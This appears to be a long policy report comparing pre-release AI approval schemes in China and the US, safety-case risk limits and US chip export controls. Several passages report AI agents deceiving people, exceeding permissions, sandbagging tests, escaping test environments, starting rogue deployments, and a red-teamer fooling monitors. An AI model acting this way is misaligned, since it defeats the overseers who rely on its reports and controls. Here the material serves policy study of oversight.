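The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also testing the models themselves in batches, with many questions about political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said that the company failed the first time for unclear reasons and passed the second time, and that the whole process took months. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the decision.

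The CAC counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024, 238 of which had registered that year. Another 105 applications had used the simpler procedure. The 238 filings average about eight for each of the 31 provincial-level offices, though Beijing and Shanghai handle far more.

Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size, and use it for research for years, without filing anything. A service sold only abroad is also exempt. Publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) for download may not count as offering a service, but a company that runs a public chatbot on those weights must file.

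### OpenAI's proposal for a test without a veto

The American body closest to this role is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026). The tests cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, but the government did not disclose the terms or what would happen if a model did badly.

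OpenAI proposed making such tests compulsory in a blueprint published in June. Khan (2026) reviewed it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Under the proposal, once CAISI had enough expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would test their capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model, and CAISI could not block it. The developer would publish the findings with its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

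Khan objects that this rule restricts developers least when CAISI is busiest. Suppose one evaluation takes a team four weeks, the deadline is 30 days, and CAISI has two teams. They could evaluate about 26 models a year, more than enough for five developers that each release four. But if four companies each submit a model in the same week, two of those models will be released untested. A company that expects a bad result would also have a reason to submit during a busy week.

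Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI runs late. This seems better than automatic approval or automatic refusal, because refusal would let an underfunded agency stop the industry by doing nothing.

Funding also constrains CAISI. A draft House bill implied about $100 million a year, which at an illustrative $400,000 per expert would pay for 250 people and leave nothing for secure computers. Khan expects the main shortage to be of experts, because AI companies can pay them much more. The government also lacks agreed ways to measure some of the dangers OpenAI lists, including loss of control and AI that improves itself. CAISI would develop those measurements with the companies it evaluates, so Khan worries that the industry would in effect write its own test.

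Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published a competing one modelled on aviation safety. Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism.

### Voluntary on paper

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same week OpenAI's blueprint appeared. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. Developers can give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry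 officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier, and the two sides disagreed about a possible way to bypass its safeguards (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*).

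OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic made later requests hard to refuse.

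Congress has not given any agency the power to license AI models. According to Just Security, courts would probably quickly block a compulsory scheme that no statute authorized. The administration has avoided testing this in court by combining export controls with requests.

Outsiders can't see what standard a model must meet. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what was still unknown. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The paper recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money.

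The newest part is an accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, the same day the White House issued an order on superintelligence (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Faisal (2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, but face no penalty for missing that deadline. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

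### Three bills with a power to block

Congress has not passed a law on government checks before AI models are released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force.

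Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would not require prior approval, but it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

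Even a company spending $10 billion a quarter, or about $110 million a day, would notice that penalty. The July bill's fine for developing a frontier model without registering was only $10,000 a day (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

The July bill went to House committees on 23 July with six sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its Republican lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version. Like Casar's token tax, these bills will have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass them by early January.

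### How the two countries compare

| | China's filing system | OpenAI's proposal | US practice since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | yes | no | none in the order, but officials have used export controls and requests |
| Deadline | none in the Interim Measures | fixed by law; if CAISI misses it, the company may release | up to 30 days of access before partners get the model |
| Evidence | the provider's own tests, mostly of content, plus officials' questions | CAISI's tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards | a classified benchmark of hacking ability |
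| Staff | provincial and national CAC offices | CAISI, perhaps on $100 million a year | the NSA and other agencies, in unpublished numbers |

China has firm legal authority to refuse a release but mostly uses it to enforce content rules. The United States tests for abilities that are more dangerous, but relies on improvised legal tools to act on the results. The workloads also differ. China registered about 20 services a month in 2024, whereas Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. American officials could therefore examine each model much more closely, and might not need the network of private assessors that OpenAI proposes.

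### Delays, favourites and control of content

Baidu showed its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August, when the first approvals were granted. Part of that gap was probably ordinary product testing. The delay caused by government review is easier to measure for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI was ready to launch and had to wait 12 days for clearance for the broad release. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default (RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)).

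Delays from checks before release don't build up from one model to the next, as they do under a frozen cap on compute, because the developer can train the next model while the current one waits. If every model has to wait 30 days, the tenth is released 30 days late, the same as the first.

A check can also favour established companies. China's simpler procedure for services built on a registered model gives start-ups a reason to use a larger company's model instead of offering their own. In the United States, the trusted partners get new models early, and the government has published no criteria for choosing these partners. The Center for American Progress warns that this secrecy could let officials give one political party's committee early access before an election and deny it to the other, but it gives no example of this happening.

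The treatment of Anthropic is harder to dismiss, because the administration was already in a legal fight with the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action arbitrary and suggests that officials wanted to hurt a company they disliked. But the model may have had a dangerous flaw even if officials were hostile to Anthropic, and without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell which of the two led to the action.

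China's official test includes content control. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says the state now has a veto over which AI products citizens may use and what those products may output. It fears that an American president with power over releases could extract similar concessions. The left-leaning Center for American Progress shares this fear and points to Trump's order against "woke AI". Neither has shown that American officials demanded changes to a model's political content as a condition of release.

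### What a check at release misses

By the time a company asks to release a model, it has finished training it and may have used it internally for months. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a check before release would have come too late. Nor would such a check stop someone from stealing the weights before release. China's system exempts internal use, and the American order lets developers choose whether to offer their models. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would still come after training, though the bill would also allow CAISI to limit the growth of capabilities or of the inputs to development.

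A delay at release may even encourage internal use. Suppose a new model would lead the market for six months. A 30-day wait would cost the company about a sixth of that period's sales, but its researchers could use the model from the first day. A longer wait makes it more attractive to use the chips for research in the meantime. Companies publish little about how they use unreleased models, so it is hard to tell whether any have done this.

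OpenAI acknowledges in its blueprint that tests triggered by release may not give governments enough information, and proposes adding periodic outside assessments of internal use, security and progress towards self-improving AI. The July FRONTIER Act would have required large developers to send the government a summary of risks from internal use at least every three months, unless the two sides agreed on another schedule.

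Supporters of release checks can reply that release is the easiest stage to observe. A company that wants customers has to announce its product, and officials can check online whether it is on sale. Most people who would misuse a model also need the company to release it, since fraudsters and amateur hackers can't normally get into a laboratory's internal systems. A release check can therefore prevent a lot of misuse without inspectors examining every experiment.

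This argument is strongest for open-weight models. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can cut off access, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so refusing approval is only useful before publication. Yet a Chinese developer that publishes weights without running a public service appears to need no approval under the Interim Measures, and Americans can download those weights without waiting for an NSA check.

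## Safety-case approval with a limit on risk

The most ambitious option in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals would have outside assessors judge the danger of everything a company plans to do next, rather than check one finished model at release. The company could continue only while its estimated risk stayed below a legal limit, and it would use safety cases to persuade the assessors that its risk was below that limit.

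### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as that a reactor will not release dangerous amounts of radiation. The writers break it into narrower claims until they can support each one with test results, calculations or operating records. They also have to argue that the evidence supports the claims, and many cases fail at this step.

Suppose an AI company wants to let a coding agent work on its internal systems, and claims that the agent won't set up hidden copies of itself. It can argue that the agent lacks the skill, that monitoring would catch it, or that it wouldn't try. To show that the agent lacks the skill, the company might report that it failed 20 easier tasks. This evidence supports the claim only if the agent was doing its best, because a model that recognises a test might fail on purpose. A good assessor looks for missing steps like this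 one in the company's argument.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points to nuclear power, where operators need safety cases to build and run a plant. Britain began licensing nuclear sites after the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, and required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the operator, who knows the plant best and has to look for hazards that aren't on any inspector's checklist.

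People can also treat a safety case as paperwork and fail to find the dangers it is meant to identify. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed serious design flaws.

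### What AI companies have written so far

In October 2025, Anthropic published a practice version of a safety case, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It examined whether the company's deployed models might take misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Alongside it, Anthropic released an internal review and one by METR (2025), which had seen the unredacted report and interviewed key employees. METR warned that its review practices would not work against a developer trying to game them.

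Later reports cover similar ground. In February 2026 Anthropic described the threat as a model using its access inside a powerful organisation to plant security holes or manipulate decisions. Its verdicts on misalignment have become gradually less comfortable:

| Report | Models | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | those deployed by summer 2025 | very low, but not fully negligible |
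| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | those in use by mid-July, including an unreleased one | low |

In the April report, Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. By August it had found a gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Any safety case that relied on that classifier during those months was partly wrong.

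None of these verdicts is a number, so a regulator couldn't compare them with a limit of 1% a month. "Low" could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in twenty to another.

### Anthropic's case on automated research

Another part of the February report claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Much of the evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of AI research skills, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of staff who used the model.

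METR (2026) found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on full automation. AI could greatly speed up research, and add to the danger, before it could do all of the work.

METR also thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Even if 16 employees all said that a model could not replace a researcher, as many as 17% of their colleagues might still disagree, at the 95% confidence level. Such a survey also doesn't estimate the probability of a catastrophe, because it only covers whether a model can do a job.

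METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Under a licensing system, an assessor would have had to refuse this case, or at least send it back, even though the model was probably safe.

The August report raised a harder problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Its private central estimate was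 just below two, and it thought that exceeding two was plausible, so a reader of the public version would have been more confident than the company that the speedup was below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

### A limit of 1% a month

Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, the government would appoint several independent assessors and give them the same access as employees. Each would estimate the risk that a company's operations would create over a specified future period. The regulator would take a weighted average of these estimates, using the same weights for every company. Each company would have to keep its average under the limit.

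The group's example limit is an average of roughly 1% existential risk per company per month. The group assumes an 18-month takeoff, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. It also assumes that racing through this period would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that its scheme could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

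If n companies each add a risk r in every month that nothing has yet gone wrong, the chance of catastrophe after m months is about

1 − (1 − r)ⁿᵐ

If three companies each run a 1% risk per month for 17 months, their combined risk is 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or 40%. Over 18 months it is 42%, so the arithmetic is correct. But the calculation counts risk only over the length of a full-speed takeoff, and the scheme is meant to slow takeoff by up to about a year.

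| Companies, each at 1% a month | After 17 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 26% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 70% |

If takeoff took 30 months, the limit for each of three companies would have to be about 0.57% a month to keep the total risk at 40%. The table also shows that limiting each company's risk doesn't limit the total, which rises whenever another company reaches the frontier. Dividing a national allowance among the companies would limit the total, but it would cause a fight over the shares.

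The group would allow a risk above 1% in the most dangerous months, because the early part of takeoff probably carries less risk. So 1% is an average, and the legal maximum would be higher.

### One in a billion per flight-hour

The AI Futures Project contrasts its figure of 1% a month with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a catastrophic failure condition. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is about 14 in a million per hour, or about 14,000 times the aviation figure. A crash kills hundreds of people at most, whereas the AI limit concerns the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity.

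Aviation regulators derived their risk limit from experience. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. The regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per ten million flight-hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided that limit equally among them.

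Engineers can show that they meet such a low risk limit by combining tested parts. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. This calculation is much harder to apply to AI safeguards because their failures may not be independent. When a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may share the same flaw, and the monitor may even help the copy it is supposed to catch.

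The group accepts such a high limit because it thinks a much stricter one might stop American development while China's continued. If China adopted similar rules, the United States could lower the limit. The group also thinks even a 1% limit would be extremely hard to meet when AI is changing so fast. Companies might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model caught seeking unmonitored access to the data centre, and the assessors would need reason to believe that managers would follow those plans.

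This makes the scheme quite different from safety approval in other industries. A nuclear regulator that approves a plant judges the remaining danger acceptable. Here the government would approve a danger that hardly anyone would call acceptable, because it believes it can't get a lower one.

### Why a limit on risk might work better than a cap

A cap on the share of compute spent on research causes most of its delay early in takeoff, while models are relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have the delay late in takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help with safety research. A limit on risk shifts the delay later automatically. If a company's monthly risk at full speed would rise from 0.25% to 4% over takeoff, a 1% limit would not slow the company at first, but by the end would force it to cut its risk to a quarter of that level.

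A risk limit also rewards safer designs. Suppose one way of building models is ten times less efficient but leaves their reasoning readable. A company that chose it under a compute cap would get a tenth of the useful work from its allowance, but under a risk limit, the safer method might be the reason the company is allowed to continue. The same goes for expensive monitoring and for withdrawing a model that staff have caught misbehaving.

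A company can comply with a monthly limit by spreading the same risk over more months, a weakness that the group doesn't discuss. Suppose one stage of development carries a 4% risk however long it takes. A company that finishes it in one month breaks the limit, but if it takes four months, it adds about 1% a month and complies, even though the total is still almost 4%. Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to make the stage safer. An overall risk budget for takeoff would deal with this better, though the assessors would also have to estimate how much of takeoff was left.

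### Can anyone estimate a risk of 1%?

No one has a validated method for estimating the chance of an AI takeover, and one can't be developed quickly from experience. The group's estimate of 75% for a full-speed takeoff works out at about 2.5% per company per month. Three companies would have a 60% chance of getting through 17 months without a catastrophe if the true monthly risk per company were 1%, and a 27% chance if it were 2.5%. A regulator would therefore learn little from such a period about whether the limit had been met. Assessors could at least build a track record on more frequent events, such as agents escaping from tests.

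They would also have to agree on what they were estimating. The AI Futures Project considers dating a takeover from when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centres, or from much later, when a billion people are dead. The earlier definition gives governments a chance to act, but it is vaguer and may be harder to agree on.

When assessors disagree about the risk, whether a company meets the limit can depend on how their estimates are combined. Suppose the limit is 1% and three assessors estimate 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 3.7%, over the limit, while the geometric average is exactly 1%. Under the ordinary average, the company could meet the limit just by persuading the most worried assessor to lower their estimate to 1.9%. A median would resist that pressure, but it would ignore a lone assessor who had noticed a real danger.

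### What METR found inside the companies

METR has come closest to doing this job. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR looked at what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harm, and whether safeguards would stop them.

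METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

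METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models have to do their hard thinking in text that monitors can read, so METR concluded that the same attack would be very hard for these models. That conclusion would no longer hold if a future model could plan without writing its reasoning down.

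A regulator could act on this evidence about danger, but it contains no probability of catastrophe, as the AI Futures Project points out.

METR's next project shows how much harder it would be to put a number on the risk. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Benchmark scores provide some evidence of the speed of progress, but there would be no similar evidence of the chance of a takeover until it was too late.

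Many experts had expected a lower figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If a monthly risk estimate were similarly too low, the company could exceed its limit before assessors corrected the estimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that measurement isn't getting easier.

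### Independence, pressure and scarce expertise

The terms assessors work under have improved quickly. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it had ten business days of access, and Anthropic could edit the summary. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment or its compliance with company policy. Anthropic could still have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it asked for no redactions.

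Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team in October. According to Sizov's Ukrainian report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026), the six researchers get company laptops and office space, and Anthropic has given up its veto.

Better access has not made the evidence public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. A regulator with a right to the full text could work with this arrangement, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

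Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against relying on METR as an independent assessor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A law could solve the last problem by giving assessors a right of entry. The social ties are harder to remove, because the people who understand frontier models best have mostly worked with one another.

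Companies would also look for lenient assessors. Anthropic proposes that an official system rate evaluators and assign them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The AI Futures Project's fixed weights serve a similar purpose, since a company couldn't drop an assessor who gave it an unfavorable estimate. The project still expects companies to put heavy pressure on assessors, and fears that a badly run scheme would displace rules that are harder to game.

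Staffing three teams of METR's size at each of three companies would take only about 23 people. But METR's team spent eleven weeks on a single question, and a monthly estimate would also have to cover alignment, security, monitoring and the company's plans. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. That much money could pay for the assessors, but they would be as hard to recruit as the experts CAISI needs.

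A monthly limit could also distort research, because it rewards work that lowers next month's risk, such as better monitoring, more than alignment work that might take three years to succeed. The AI Futures Project concedes this and adds that short-term assessments may miss the harm done when a competitor steals or copies a model. A separate minimum for safety research would help reduce the distortion.

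### A licence to punish

Political favouritism is harder to prove under a risk limit than under a compute limit, because a risk estimate depends on judgement. Suppose the limit is 1%, and an assessor puts one company's risk at 0.9% and its rival's at 1.1%. The rival may have to stop work, and it could hardly prove that the assessor's decision was political. A compute limit is the same for every company, and an official who lets a favoured company exceed it leaves evidence in the chip records.

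The worry that a government would misuse safety approval is more than theoretical. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, citing security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A government with a legal power to halt any company whose estimated risk was too high could have done much more damage with less explanation. It could also pressure assessors to pass a company it favoured, which would be harder to notice because nobody would complain.

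Congress could reduce the danger by fixing the assessors' terms of office, requiring written reasons, and letting a court see the redacted evidence. A court can check whether assessors followed the procedure and treated similar companies alike, but it can't easily check whether an estimate of 1.1% was right. The AI Futures Project calls a well-run version of this scheme ideal but recommends starting with cruder rules, and this problem is a strong reason to keep those rules as a backstop even after the assessors have gained experience.

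### Before training, during research or before internal use

Belfield proposes introducing approval gradually. Companies would first notify the government of a planned frontier run, and later submit a structured case that the run was acceptably safe, covering the model's expected abilities, the company's security and its testing plans. Eventually a regulator could refuse permission, as regulators already can for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Independent testing would continue during training. Before release, the regulator would make a further decision and could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training.

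| Approval needed before | What assessors can examine | What a refusal prevents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a training run | forecasts, security and test plans | the model from existing | no one can test the model yet |
| the next period of research | experiments, internal agents, logs and staff | dangerous work of any kind | needs permanent access |
| internal use | the trained model | the model from working on company systems | thieves can already steal the weights |

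Of these, only approval before training stops a dangerous model from existing, but assessors have to rely on forecasts. Belfield expects the burden to be light, because only a few companies can afford frontier runs and each does one or two a year. Writing in 2024, he assumes that larger runs drive most progress. Developers now make large gains through reinforcement learning and repeated updates, so a regulator would have to decide which of these counted as a new run.

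Requiring approval before training also slows development more, because these delays, unlike delays before release, can build up from one model to the next. If each run builds on the last and needs a 30-day review, ten runs could take 300 days longer. Companies could recover some of that time by preparing the next case early or by using the wait to run more experiments, which the rule would not cover.

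Requiring approval before internal use gives assessors a real model to test. It would also cover models that a check before release would miss, such as the unreleased model in Anthropic's August report, which the company was already using. But testing is dangerous when a model can break out of the test environment, as OpenAI's did before attacking Hugging Face, so the approval would have to cover that environment as well.

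METR thinks that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for addressing misalignment than a report on each model at release. The AI Futures Project's scheme takes that approach and is the only one discussed here that covers the experiments between training runs. It also demands the most from assessors, who would need to keep up with thousands of jobs and agents. A regulator could combine it with Belfield's approval process for the largest training runs, where a single decision carries the most risk and the company has to plan months ahead anyway.

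## US controls on chip exports

Chips are the only part of AI development where a government has tried a cap, an approval system and a tax. The United States adopted quotas on AI chip exports to most of the world but withdrew them before they took effect. It licenses sales to China and takes a share of the proceeds. The controls are meant to hold back China's armed forces and AI industry, not to slow AI everywhere, and American developers can buy as many chips as they can afford.

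The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, first restricted sales of the fastest AI chips to China in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits a year later and began to require licences for exports to countries such as the United Arab Emirates, because officials feared that Chinese companies were using chips there. In December 2024 the Bureau also restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says one aim of the 2024 rules was to delay China's development of advanced AI, which makes them an official attempt at pacing, though only in one country.

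The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened the controls. It dropped the worldwide quotas in 2025 and allowed sales of a faster chip to China in January 2026. In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment. In November it restricted renting chips to Chinese companies in other countries.

The Bureau measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The table combines the main rules from January and November 2026. "Chinese companies" includes foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese parent.

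| Destination of the chips | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buyers in China, chips up to about the speed of Nvidia's H200 | licence decided case by case, with conditions |
| Buyers in China, faster chips | licence normally refused |
| Chinese companies in other countries | licence normally refused |
| Data centres anywhere that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies | licence decided case by case |
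| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | licence required, except for American companies if the seller files reports |
| Close allies such as Britain and Japan | generally no licence |

### The Diffusion Framework's quotas

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes the framework's three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips freely, arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy almost none, and every other country had a quota. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the main limits as numbers of chips.

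| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary buyers in a middle-tier country, combined | 50,000, or 100,000 if the government signed a security agreement |
| A small order | about 1,700, with no licence and no effect on the quota |
| A vetted company from a middle-tier country | 320,000 over two years, outside the quota |
| A vetted cloud company from the US or an ally | 7% of its chips in any one middle-tier country |

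The rule set the country quota at 790 million TPP, which is about 50,000 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,800). Faster chips would have used it up sooner. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), slower chips below the control threshold, including Nvidia's H20, didn't count towards it. Exporters would have stated the TPP of each order, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would have published how much of each quota was left (Mayer Brown, 2025). The Bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) says the Bureau would normally approve licences until a country reached its quota and refuse them afterwards, which would have rewarded buyers who ordered early, whatever they wanted the chips for.

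The quotas were looser than they looked. Small orders did not count towards them, so thirty buyers placing one each could have matched a whole country's quota. A single buyer with 50,000 H100s at 50% utilisation could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 47 days. Vetted American cloud companies had to keep at least half their controlled chips in the United States. The Framework would therefore have affected where companies trained frontier models much more than how many they trained.

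Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the AI diffusion rule. They argued that countries facing quotas would buy from Huawei instead. Biden officials replied that China couldn't yet meet its own demand, let alone export large numbers of AI chips. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* also opposed the rule. Amodei and the House committee on competition with China supported it.

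The Trump administration withdrew the Framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The middle tier included India and almost two dozen NATO members. Nobody ever enforced the quotas, so they provide evidence about how hard it is to keep a chip cap that offends so many friendly governments, but not about whether such a cap works.

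The withdrawal caused confusion because the Bureau stopped enforcing the Framework but left its text in the regulations until November 2026. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in which Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could have bought advanced chips without a licence. Trump officials dispute that the gap existed. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said these subsidiaries had needed licences since before the Framework.

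### How officials decide a licence

Exporters apply for a license to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which consults other agencies. Until January 2026, officials presumed they would deny licenses to export chips like the H200 to China unless the exporter showed why its sale should be an exception. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule lists as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900.

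To qualify, the exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. The buyer must describe its physical security and screen its own customers, and military users may not have access to the chips, even remotely. The exporter must also list any cloud customers from China and seven other places. A buyer that rents out the chips needs the Bureau's agreement before passing models trained on them to users not listed in the application. An independent American laboratory must also carry out tests in the United States on a sample from every shipment.

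The January rule also caps total exports of each chip to China at half of what American customers have received since the chip's launch. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could get up to 500,000, ten times the Framework's basic quota for a middle-tier country.

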